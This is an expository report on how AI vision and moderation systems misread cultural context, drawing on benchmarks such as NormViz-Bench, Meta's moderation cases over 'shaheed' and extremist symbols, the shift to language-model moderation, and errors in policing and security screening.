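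GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o appear to flag too little rather than too much, although F1 alone doesn't show this. If GPT-5.2's flags were at least as accurate as random ones, its F1 of 17.9 means it caught between 10% and 18% of the offensive images. The same calculation gives 11% to 23% for GPT-4o, compared with the 87% it caught on MC-SIGNS.

GPT-4o raised many false alarms on MC-SIGNS and missed most of the offences in NormViz-Bench. The answer options may be part of the reason. MC-SIGNS offered "hateful", "offensive", "rude" and "not offensive", so three of the four choices counted as a flag, compared with one of three in NormViz-Bench. MC-SIGNS also shows isolated gestures from a list of notorious ones, while NormViz-Bench shows whole scenes in which most behaviour is acceptable. A developer who had seen only one of these results would badly misjudge the other, and neither is a good guide to how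 often the model would flag real posts or footage.

### Seeing and judging

A model can fail on the koi plate because it doesn't notice that there are four fish, or because it doesn't know that four is unlucky. The researchers tried to tell these failures apart in the experiment with descriptions. The descriptions were the texts they had used to create or find the pictures, such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". A model that reads this description doesn't have to work out what the picture shows, and only has to judge what the scene means in the country concerned.

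GPT-5.2 scored 22.7% with the picture and 45.3% with the description alone. It must therefore have failed on many pairs because it misread the picture or overlooked the detail that mattered. But even with the description, it failed on more than half of the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that judging the scene is harder than reading the picture.

That conclusion is probably right, and if anything the experiment makes judging look easier than it is. A description of a busy scene normally leaves most things out, but these descriptions include the detail that decides the answer. For the village wedding, the equivalent would be to tell the model that men are firing rifles into the air beside a wedding procession, which leaves little to judge. The researchers call the results generous upper bounds and say they don't cleanly separate seeing from judging. Some of the remaining errors may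 also be disputes about the labels, because even people who know the custom can't always tell "meaningful" from "neutral".

Most models did better with the description alone than with the description and the picture together. GPT-5.2, for example, dropped from 45.3% to 37.8% when the picture was added. The researchers suggest that the models have rarely learned to connect pictures with cultural meanings, so the picture acts as noise. Another possible explanation is that some pictures contradicted the text, because the local judges removed pairs in which the image was a bad match for its description but kept partial matches.

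Nikandrou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could describe far more cultural concepts than it could recognise in photographs, which made perception seem like the main obstacle. NormViz-Bench suggests that models also struggle with judgement, even when they are given a written description of the scene.

### Which countries are harder?

Regional averages were lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and higher for Western Europe and parts of South America. For each country, the researchers also counted how many of the 21 models scored below their own overall average.

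| Country | Models below their own average (of 21) |
|---|---|
| India, Kenya | 17 |
| Indonesia | 16 |
| China, Peru, United States, Vietnam | 15 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, France | 3 to 6 |

The United States is among the harder countries and Egypt is among the easier ones, so these results don't fit the idea that models understand only the West. Chance may have played a part, because the benchmark has only 92 American pairs, compared with 410 from Vietnam. All the models were tested on the same 92 pairs, so a few strange ones could have lowered many models' scores. The count also doesn't show how far below average a model was.

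The researchers theorize that there are few American pairs because Americans put more of their meaning into words, which leaves fewer visible customs. If so, the American customs in the test may be unusual ones. The difficulty for developers is that a country's reputation as "well represented in the data" did not predict its score on this test.

### From etiquette to real footage

Generated or edited pictures make up 92.8% of NormViz-Bench. Real photographs were harder for the leading models. Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 58.4 on generated images, 52.6 on edited ones and 37.0 on real photographs. GPT-5.2 fell less, from 47.0 to 40.5. Real scenes are more cluttered, and nobody has arranged them to make the relevant object easy to see. The overall scores therefore probably overstate how well the models would do on ordinary photographs, although only about 235 pairs used real photographs.

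Only 38.6% of the 21,743 annotations passed the quality checks, and 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs remained. This strict filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy and removes many bad pictures, but it also removes customs that local people disagree about, which a system in use would encounter too. GPT-4o had already filtered the customs and pictures before any person saw them, so it could have removed customs it misunderstood.

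The 212 annotators, about 13 per country, came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They are probably more urban and more used to the internet than the population as a whole. To qualify, they had to label at least four of five clear example pairs correctly, so people can evidently do this task when the pair is clear. The researchers didn't report how a fresh group of local people would score on the full benchmark, so it is hard to say where between 25% and 100% a perfect model could score.

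The customs in NormViz-Bench concern meals, gifts, greetings, festivals and behaviour in public, and none of the scenes involve a possible arrest or shooting. A targeting system has a narrower task and may be specially trained for it, so it could do better than a general model does here. It could also do worse, because its video is shot from far above and the people in it may be only a few pixels tall. A score of 25.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often a system would misjudge the wedding, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a model which recognises rifles, drums and a procession will also correctly interpret what they mean together.

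### A flag in the corner

Most cultural tests show one thing at a time, but real scenes mix things from different places. Irawan and colleagues tested whether models can keep them apart. They used pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries and added a flag, a landmark or both from another country. One picture shows the Filipino dish adobo with a Brazilian flag. The models had to name the object and its country of origin.

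To add the distraction, the researchers either pasted a small flag or landmark into a corner, no more than a fifth of the picture's width or height, or used an image generator to blend it into the scene. All 14 model settings they tested became less accurate, including those from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4% and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9%. Blending lowered accuracy by an average of 17.34%, about twice the 8.43% average for pasting.

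Adding a flag or landmark hurt the models' ability to name the country much more than their ability to name the object. The less accurate a model was, the more often its wrong answers matched the country of the added flag or landmark (a correlation of −0.76). This makes it unlikely that the additions merely made the pictures harder to see, since trouble seeing the object wouldn't lead a model to the added country in particular.

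A flag is good evidence of where somebody took a photograph, but poor evidence of where a dish comes from, which was the question. A person in a hurry might rely on the flag too. Some of Gemini's written reasoning shows how the mistake happens. In one case, the model first described a garment as looking West or Central African, then mentioned the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and began searching for the name of a Congolese garment. When there was a landmark, it sometimes dismissed the building as irrelevant and returned to the object. Landmarks and flags together had more influence, because they seemed to confirm each other.

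Letting models reason at length before answering did not significantly improve their results on either the original or the altered pictures. *CultureVLM* had found the same for recognition with older models. More reasoning can't help much if it starts from the wrong clue, and it may even produce a better argument for the wrong answer.

GPT-5's accuracy fell most in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa. It was relatively stable in Southeast Asia, perhaps because researchers there have recently published large collections of local data. When GPT-5 was wrong and had not followed the planted clue, it named India, China and Japan unusually often. Irawan and colleagues suspect that pictures from these countries are especially common in the training data. If they are right, plenty of data about a country helps a model recognise its customs, but can also lead the model to attribute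 pictures from elsewhere to that country.

The test covers dishes, clothes and instruments. The researchers left out festivals because a festival has no single object to identify, so the test is only indirectly relevant to the wedding. An armed group's flag on a passing truck could plausibly affect a targeting model in the same way that the Brazilian flag affected how models identified the adobo, but the researchers didn't test that.

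### Scissors on the floor

*Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025) is the closest of these studies to a safety decision. Anemeta and Rzepka asked parents, carers and school staff in Japan and Poland to photograph rooms that contained possible dangers, such as scissors, cables and small toys. They then showed 16 of the pictures to 48 people, who named up to three dangers, rated them and recommended what to do, answering in English, French, Japanese or Polish. Five GPT and Gemini models did the same task in all four languages.

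People and models agreed closely about obvious dangers. For scissors, the similarity between their descriptions was 0.997, where 1 means identical. This score compares wording, so it shows that both groups named the same object, but not that they noticed it equally often. The detailed comparison of dangers also rests on a single picture. Still, the agreement is unsurprising, because scissors are sharp in both countries and a model can recognize the danger without knowing local customs.

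The speakers and the models differed more in their advice. Removing the object made up 64% of Polish speakers' recommendations and 55% of the models'. Japanese speakers suggested moving the object elsewhere in the room (17.8%) more often than the models did. The models were more likely to recommend that an adult supervise the child closely.

The comparison included only nine Polish and 13 Japanese speakers, so differences of this size could easily come from a few individuals. Anemeta and Rzepka argue that models need more human-like judgement of context before anyone relies on them for childcare. Their comparison shows that the models' advice differed from people's, but not whose advice would have prevented more accidents.

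## What has gone wrong in content moderation?

Social media platforms use systems similar to those tested in benchmarks, but they apply them to people's posts rather than pictures researchers chose, so mistakes can harm users. Much of the public evidence about these mistakes comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 Meta created the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its decisions and can ask how its systems work. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta can reject its recommendations about rules and systems.

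### The path of a post

Most of the cases below involve Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. The policy depends on a confidential list of terrorists, hate groups and criminals that Meta has "designated", which draws heavily on US government lists. Until December 2023 the policy banned praise for the most dangerous tier. It now bans glorifying that tier, along with "unclear references", meaning posts whose intent Meta can't make out. Users may still report on designated people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them.

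An automated classifier then estimates how likely a post is to break the rule. Depending on the score, Meta leaves the post alone, sends it to a human reviewer or removes it. Meta also compares pictures and videos with banks of material it has already judged, as Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes. A match shows that the picture or video is the same, but a new caption may have changed its meaning.

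Human reviewers, many of whom work for outside companies, check many of the posts that the software passes on, starting with those that seem most severe, most viral and most likely to break a rule. A small number of hard cases go "on escalation" to Meta's own policy specialists, who can consider more context. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), reviewers' decisions also become training data for the classifiers, so their misunderstandings can spread to the software.

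A user whose post Meta removes can appeal to the company, and the Oversight Board reviews some cases after that. The removal may also add a strike, a mark against the account, and enough strikes can lead to suspension. If Meta reverses the removal, it also cancels the strike.

### The word that Meta removed most

Meta translates the Arabic word *shaheed* as "martyr", but the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains that the word has many other uses. It can mean bearing witness. It is a given name and, in some regions, a surname. People use it for someone who dies in an accident, a war or a natural disaster, or while performing a religious duty. They also use it for victims of terrorism. The New Zealand government, for example, called the victims of the Christchurch shooting *shuhada*, the plural.

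Meta's rule did not account for this variety. If a post called a designated person *shaheed*, Meta presumed that the post praised that person and removed it. The usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and the user got a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one. Although the rule covered only uses of the word for designated people, Meta told the Board that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

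The Board gave hypothetical examples of posts that Meta would remove under this rule: a government using the honorific to announce the death of a designated person, a human rights defender condemning the state for summarily executing such a person, and a resident complaining about the condition of a road named after one. Meta accepted that it had been removing posts that were not meant as praise, particularly posts by Arabic speakers.

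In all three examples, the misreading comes from the policy itself. A classifier that removes the complaint about the road has applied the policy correctly, and so has a reviewer who upholds the removal. An appeal only sends the case to another person who applies the same policy.

The Board was also concerned about errors later in the process. Suppose someone mourns a relative as *shaheed* and condemns the designated attackers by name. The post breaks no rule, but it contains both the word and a designated name, so a classifier or a hurried reviewer could easily remove it. The Board thought the blanket rule made such errors more common because it discouraged people from looking at context.

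Meta had known about the problem for years. It began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not settle on a new one. In February 2023 it asked the Board to consider three options. The first was to keep the ban. The second was to allow the word only in posts that qualified as reporting, discussion or condemnation and contained no other praise or signs of violence. The third was to drop the requirement about purpose but keep the one about praise and violence. Meta said the second option would be much harder to build, because a person or a system would first have to work out the purpose of each post.

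In March 2024 the Board recommended a version of the third option. Meta would remove a post that called a designated person *shaheed* only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to a designated event such as a terrorist attack. The Board rejected some of the other signals Meta had suggested, such as military language, as too broad.

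A picture of a weapon is also ambiguous, as the village wedding shows. The Board noted that news reports about a militant's death often show the person armed without glorifying anything, so it asked Meta to keep the exceptions available even when a signal was present. Meta replied that it may be hard, at scale, to tell whether a post with such a photograph is neutral discussion. The new rule requires this judgement less often, but the difficult posts still depend on it.

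### The case for keeping the ban

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, while the Board was finishing its opinion. The Board delayed publication and commissioned a study of how people were using *shaheed*. Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties in Gaza and mentioned no designated person or group. The study is good evidence that people usually use *shaheed* without praising terrorists, but weaker evidence about Meta's rule, because the rule covered only posts about designated people and the researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed.

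CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, analysed a very different sample in *Shaheed* (2024). The sample was 300 Facebook posts that contained the word "shaheed" and that CyberWell had flagged as highly likely to be antisemitic. Some praised designated people and had stayed up despite the ban. One of CyberWell's later examples is a post praising Ahmed Al-Ghandour, who commanded Hamas's military wing in northern Gaza.

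CyberWell chose posts that were likely to be harmful, so its sample can't show how often people use *shaheed* in harmful ways. But its argument doesn't depend on how common such uses are. CyberWell accepts that the word has legitimate uses, but objects that the Board was relying on other rules, such as the ban on glorifying violence, that Meta was already failing to enforce. If Meta misses open praise for a Hamas commander while the word is banned, it may miss more such praise once the word is allowed.

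Sacha Roytman Dratwa, chief executive of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, called *shaheed* "an honorific term for murderers", as reported in JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*. This misdescribes the word, which is also used for the people killed in Christchurch. The concern about recruitment is more serious, and some members of the Board shared it.

A minority of members wanted to keep the ban or adopt the second option. Some argued that terrorist organisations do use the word as praise and that this can encourage people to join them. Others pointed out that nobody had adequate data on how much harm the word does or how many posts Meta wrongly removes, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority replied that no research had shown the word to cause violence, although individual attackers have been drawn to martyrdom, and that the damage to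 ordinary speech was certain. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is inadequate.

Reema Moussa of the Electronic Frontier Foundation describes a joint submission with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law that urged Meta not to use automated tools to remove posts containing the word. The Board did not go that far, because it considered automation necessary to handle the volume of posts.

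Meta accepted the new rule on 2 July 2024, after testing it on a sample of real posts. It said that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, but gave no figures. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. Events in the news could also have contributed to the increase, and the figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts glorified violence, so it doesn't settle whether CyberWell's fears were justified.

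The Board had also asked Meta to publish how accurate its classifiers are in different languages, including precision and recall. At the time, Meta was testing accuracy across the policy as a whole. The Board objected that a system with a good average can do badly on a small category, such as posts containing *shaheed*. Meta has since begun to measure accuracy for each type of violation separately, but it declined to publish results by language or region. The Lebanon-based digital rights group SMEX complained that Meta had not answered the Board's questions about the thresholds for automated removal.

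### The Kolovrat and the Odal rune

Symbols cause the same difficulty as words. Neo-Nazis use the Kolovrat, a type of swastika, but so do some neo-pagans. The Odal rune comes from an alphabet that was common in parts of Europe until the seventh century. The Nazis adopted it, and white supremacists still use it, but it also appears in art and in writing about history. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (12 June 2025) revealed that Meta sorts such symbols into three groups.

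| Group | Symbols | Normal treatment | If posted without context or a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A very short list of notorious symbols that designated groups use heavily | Meta treats them as violations | Removal, plus a strike if the symbol is the main focus |
| Second | A much longer list of symbols used mostly in connection with a designated group or ideology, such as the Kolovrat | Meta treats them as violations unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion | Removal without a strike |
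| Third | A very short list of symbols with common harmless uses, such as the Odal rune | Meta allows them unless its specialists decide that the context is hateful | Removal without a strike |

Meta also removes any post that uses one of these symbols to glorify, support or represent a designated group or ideology, and issues a strike. A symbol's group matters mainly when the meaning is less obvious. Meta removes a post showing a Kolovrat unless a reviewer recognises an allowed context, but leaves up an Odal rune with a caption unless it finds a reason to remove the post.

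Meta referred three Instagram posts to the Board. The first, from 2016, showed a woman with a scarf over the lower half of her face, with the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat superimposed. In the caption, the user expressed pride in being Slavic, called the Kolovrat a symbol of faith, war, peace, hate and love, and hoped that their people would "wake up". The second, from October 2024, showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika. Her T-shirt had a rifle and the words "Defend Europe", a white supremacist slogan, in a typeface associated with the Nazis. The caption included an Odal rune.

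The third post showed artwork of an Odal rune encircling a sword, with a quotation about fate and blood from Ernst Jünger, a German writer and soldier. The caption described some of the rune's early history, left out its use by the Nazis, and offered prints for sale. Meta's specialists removed the first two posts and left this one up.

The Board agreed with all three outcomes, but its members were divided on the first post. The majority thought the references to an army and waking up, together with a promise to follow dreams "to the death", glorified white nationalism and could encourage violence. A minority saw no automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, and no direct risk of imminent harm. They suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of removing it. These experts had plenty of time and commissioned research, but they still could not agree on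 the label that a classifier would have to learn from.

If the majority was right, Meta failed to catch the first two posts, which it removed only when it was selecting cases for the Board. By then the Kolovrat post had been online for more than eight years, even though the symbol belongs to one of the groups that Meta treats more strictly. The post had fewer than 100 views, so the automated systems may never have checked it closely. The "Defend Europe" post had about 3,000 views, and its rune was in the third group, which Meta normally judges only when a post is escalated. That policy protects the artist with the sword, but it also lets a hateful use of the rune stay up until someone brings it to a specialist.

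The Board was more worried about false alarms, but could not count them. It found that Meta does not collect detailed enough data on how it enforces its rules about symbols. Meta had also not completed a systematic audit of the first or third group. The Board asked for a system to detect spikes in wrongful removals involving a particular symbol. Meta answered in August 2025 that it already had alerts for images in its banks that begin to match many harmless posts, and would keep using them.

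Such an alert works only if someone recognises that the matching posts are harmless. If reviewers believe that a Kolovrat is always a neo-Nazi sign, they will confirm the removals, and a neo-pagan's picture of a ceremony will be counted as a correct match. The alert is more useful for an image that reviewers added to the bank by accident than for a symbol they consistently misunderstand.

Just Security's *Vague by Design?* criticises both Meta and the Board. Meta's internal definition of a "reference" was wider than the public one and included incidental depictions, so Meta could remove a historical photograph with a Kolovrat in the background even if the user had broken no published rule. The public rules also conflicted. In one place Meta said it removes unclear references to hateful ideologies, in another that it may remove them, and in a third it mentioned only explicit support.

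The same article argues that the Board paid too little attention to people who disguise hateful messages. Neo-Nazis write "88" for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and others swap letters for similar-looking characters to get past keyword filters. In 2020, Al Jazeera found as many as 120 white supremacist pages on Facebook, with more than 800,000 likes in total. Some had operated openly for over a decade. One belonged to a Ukrainian metal band with "88" worked into its name. It isn't clear whether Meta's systems failed to recognize these pages as white supremacist or Meta failed to act on them.

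The Board received 100 eligible public comments on the case, 95 of them from the United States and Canada and only one from Europe, where both symbols originated. The comments were a poor guide to what the symbols mean to people who grew up with them, though the Board also commissioned research.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

A review of Meta's moderation during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine found that Meta had wrongly removed some posts and left harmful ones up. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem had led to wider violence, including Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. The Oversight Board later asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

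Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. BSR suggested two possible causes and asked Meta to investigate them further. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Its classifiers were also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and the reviewers who labeled the training data may have misunderstood it. If so, human reviewers misread the posts first, and the classifiers then learned their mistakes.

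Some of the difference came from the rules. Meta's policy incorporates US terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas, a designated group, governed Gaza, and the policy had no exception for praising such a group's work as a government. A Palestinian could therefore break the rules by praising a local public service, while an Israeli doing the same would not.

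The best-known error was a human mistake, not an AI misreading. A worker at one of Meta's contractors was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. A simple filter then hid the hashtag from everyone's search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Police had entered the mosque during prayers days before.

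Appeals corrected only some of the errors. On the busiest days, cases rose to as much as ten times the normal level, and Meta did not have enough Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. Users received strikes for posts that had broken no rule, and the strikes could make their other posts harder to find. BSR reported that the strikes stayed in place for anyone who had not appealed. A correction after the fighting could also come too late to help activists and journalists.

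Harmful posts were more likely to stay up in Hebrew than in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR concluded from internal documents and interviews that these were the main reasons Meta missed more violations in Hebrew.

Meta also left up some Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis, and wrongly removed posts from some Israeli accounts. Organisations told BSR that they had found clearly antisemitic posts still online, but BSR could not verify their data. It concluded that Meta lacked people who could recognise such content in every language it appeared in, including small European ones.

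The comparison between Arabic and Hebrew has limits. Nobody knew how common rule-breaking posts were in each language, so part of the difference in wrongful removals could reflect a difference in how often people broke the rules. Meta also had no measure of the rule-breaking posts it failed to remove. The data BSR examined was not good enough to publish in detail, so outsiders can't recalculate the results.

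BSR found no evidence that Meta had intended to harm any group, but did find several instances of what it called unintentional bias. Rights groups welcomed the review in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied partly on interviews and data from Meta, so it could have missed evidence of intent. But the causes it identified are enough to produce unequal treatment even if nobody intended it.

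In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritized sending them to the reviewers most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but published no before-and-after figures. Because of limited resources, it also decided not to track the amount of content that attacks particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Without such figures, it would be difficult to show that Meta misses less of this content than it did in 2021.

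### From classifiers to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would gradually take over much of its content enforcement. It said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that they can adapt to cultural nuance, including slang, emoji meanings and code words that vary by region. The Oversight Board describes the new systems as large language models.

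This could fix some of the failures of 2021. A model that reads Hebrew reasonably well is better than no Hebrew classifier, and the same is true for smaller languages that Meta never built a classifier for. But a model can cover a language without understanding its speakers' customs. GPT-4o, an older model from another company, covers many languages and still flagged more than half of the harmless gestures in one test.

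Meta published several results for its new systems, none broken down by language. The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of accounts impersonating the most affected celebrities by more than 80%. They found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. One system also reduced views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. None of these figures covers hate speech or the policy on dangerous organisations, where most of the cultural misreadings described above occurred.

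Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives one example of AI systems handling nuance. They detected a fake online shop because it combined a real sports retailer's logo with very low prices and a suspicious web address. Combining such clues is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what a symbol or expression means to a particular community.

Meta also said that it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses a system only once it has consistently performed better than the existing methods. This standard is sensible for scams but too easy to meet for a dialect that the existing reviewers often misunderstand, and the comparison works only if the experienced reviewers know the dialect. The rules are not changing, so a better model applying the old *shaheed* rule would still have removed the complaint about the road, perhaps more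 reliably than the old classifier.

In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that Meta would redirect more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarised Guardian interviews with Meta employees. The employees said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

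Meta rejected the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose that 90% of human reviewers' mistakes are in widely used languages and 10% are in the rest (the figures are invented). If a new system makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first set of languages and 50% more in the second, the total still falls by 13%:

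0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

The employees' account is anonymous and second-hand and gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that this has happened. Error rates for each language would show whether it has. The smaller teams are also a concern because one of Meta's main responses to the 2022 review was to send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, which works only if Meta employs enough of them.

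The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan in March, with conditions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that its benefits could include fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

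The Oversight Board announced an inquiry on 1 October 2026 in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in languages with little data and on images, video and audio, and how outsiders could audit them. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system, so it may learn more about the system's errors than it can publish. It plans to issue guidance for the whole industry.

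CyberWell (2026), which wanted Meta to keep its ban on *shaheed*, has already sent the inquiry a submission. The group now lists interpreting context as one of the persistent problems for language models. It also complains that platforms act inconsistently against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hate. Interpreting individual posts better would not correct that inconsistency.

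## What has gone wrong in policing and security screening?

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook from Beitar Illit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. It showed him smiling next to a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette, and his Arabic caption said "good morning". Facebook's translation software turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report summarised in Arab News (*'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him a few hours later.

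The photograph showed a man at work, but the mistranslation of its caption from "good morning" to "hurt them" made the bulldozer look like a weapon. Police knew of earlier attacks with construction vehicles, including one in 2014 in which a man killed a pedestrian with an excavator and overturned a bus. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that officers assumed from the false translation and the bulldozer that the man in the photograph was planning a similar attack.

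The picture was weak evidence, because construction workers have an ordinary reason to pose beside bulldozers. It seemed to confirm the translation only because the officers looked at it with the translation already in mind. The coffee and the smile fitted an innocent explanation better, but nobody seems to have given them much weight.

Real threats are so rare among posts that even software which almost never makes this mistake can flag more false threats than real ones. An Arabic speaker could have cleared up this case in seconds, but Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

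Police confirmed only part of this account. A spokeswoman said officers had detained a Palestinian for questioning over his Facebook page and released him when the suspicion proved false. Police would neither confirm nor deny the details in Haaretz, so the claim that officers relied on the translation alone comes from press reports. Morgan, in *Palestinian man arrested after Facebook wrongly translates post*, quotes a police statement that civilians had reported the post. It isn't clear whether they read Arabic or had also relied on the translation. The mistranslation itself is confirmed, because a Facebook engineering manager admitted to Gizmodo that the company's systems had misinterpreted the post.

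Nobody outside Facebook has established why the software failed. Readers who knew Arabic suggested explanations in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Several thought the man had used a colloquial short form of "may God give them a good morning", which would be less common in the formal texts that translation systems often learn from. Others suggested that the software had confused the word with a similar one, meaning "slaughter them" according to one reader and "hurt" according to another. Another reader pointed to an obscure dictionary sense, "to attack by morning". These are guesses, but the colloquial short form would fit BSR's later suspicion that Meta's classifiers handled Palestinian Arabic worse than other dialects.

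### Reading anger and intent from faces and movement

The officers in 2017 inferred a man's intentions from a picture and a few words. Some systems try to infer intentions automatically from a person's face, voice or movements, but psychologists disagree about how much these reveal.

The classic evidence for universal facial expressions comes from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971). They told short stories to the Fore people of New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the matching face from two or three photographs. The Fore usually picked the face that Americans would expect, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Critics object that offering so few choices makes people seem to agree more than they would if they described the faces freely.

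In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Carlos Crivelli and colleagues asked adolescents in Spain and in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea which of several faces was threatening. The Spaniards chose a scowl, while the Trobrianders chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners usually read as fear. A system trained on the Spanish labels would therefore confuse threatening and frightened people in the Trobriand Islands.

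The strongest recent evidence that facial expressions are partly shared across cultures is *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues. They used a neural network to label expressions in six million videos from 144 countries and compared the situations in which each expression appeared, such as weddings or sports. About 70% of the associations between expressions and situations held across 12 world regions. The network was trained on labels from human raters, so their assumptions may have affected the results in every region. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are purely local.

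Universal tendencies would not be enough for a security system, though, because it has to judge one person at one moment. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed the research on six emotions to see how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion (recall) and how often they don't make it when the emotion is absent (specificity). People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they also show anger in many other ways, and scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. The review found substantial variation between cultures, and also between situations and individuals within one culture, so local training data would solve only part of the problem.

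Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement about emotions and the difficulty of generalising across regions.

Measured error rates from real security settings are scarce. One of the few systems with published results is iBorderCtrl, a research project funded by the European Union. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. In an early test on 32 people, the system was right about three times in four. When a reporter for The Intercept later tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions truthfully, it classified four of the answers as lies.

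A test on 32 people provides little evidence about any one culture. Even if the system had been equally accurate for everyone, it would have done badly at a border. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying, and that the system catches 75% of them and clears 75% of the rest. It would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people, so about 3% of the people it flagged would be lying.

People do not clearly do better at this task. For years, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a checklist, with no AI perception system, to score airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence and concluded that people detect deception from such behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better.

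Newer systems look for suspicious patterns in people's travel and finances. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on investigations by the Associated Press and others, describes two US examples. The Border Patrol uses AI to scan records from licence plate cameras and flag vehicles whose routes look suspicious, and officers then stop the drivers. A Department of Homeland Security programme flags people for stops because of their financial activity. Such systems could plausibly mistake a community's habits, such as long drives to family gatherings or regular cash transfers to relatives abroad, for crime. Laperruque gives no case in which that happened, and no error rates for either programme.

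### Turbans and kirpans

Airport body scanners perform a much simpler task. The type common in the United States sends out radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off the body. Software marks anything unexpected on a generic outline of a person, and an officer then searches that part of the passenger's body. A turban is several metres of folded cloth, so it can trigger an alarm even when nothing is hidden in it.

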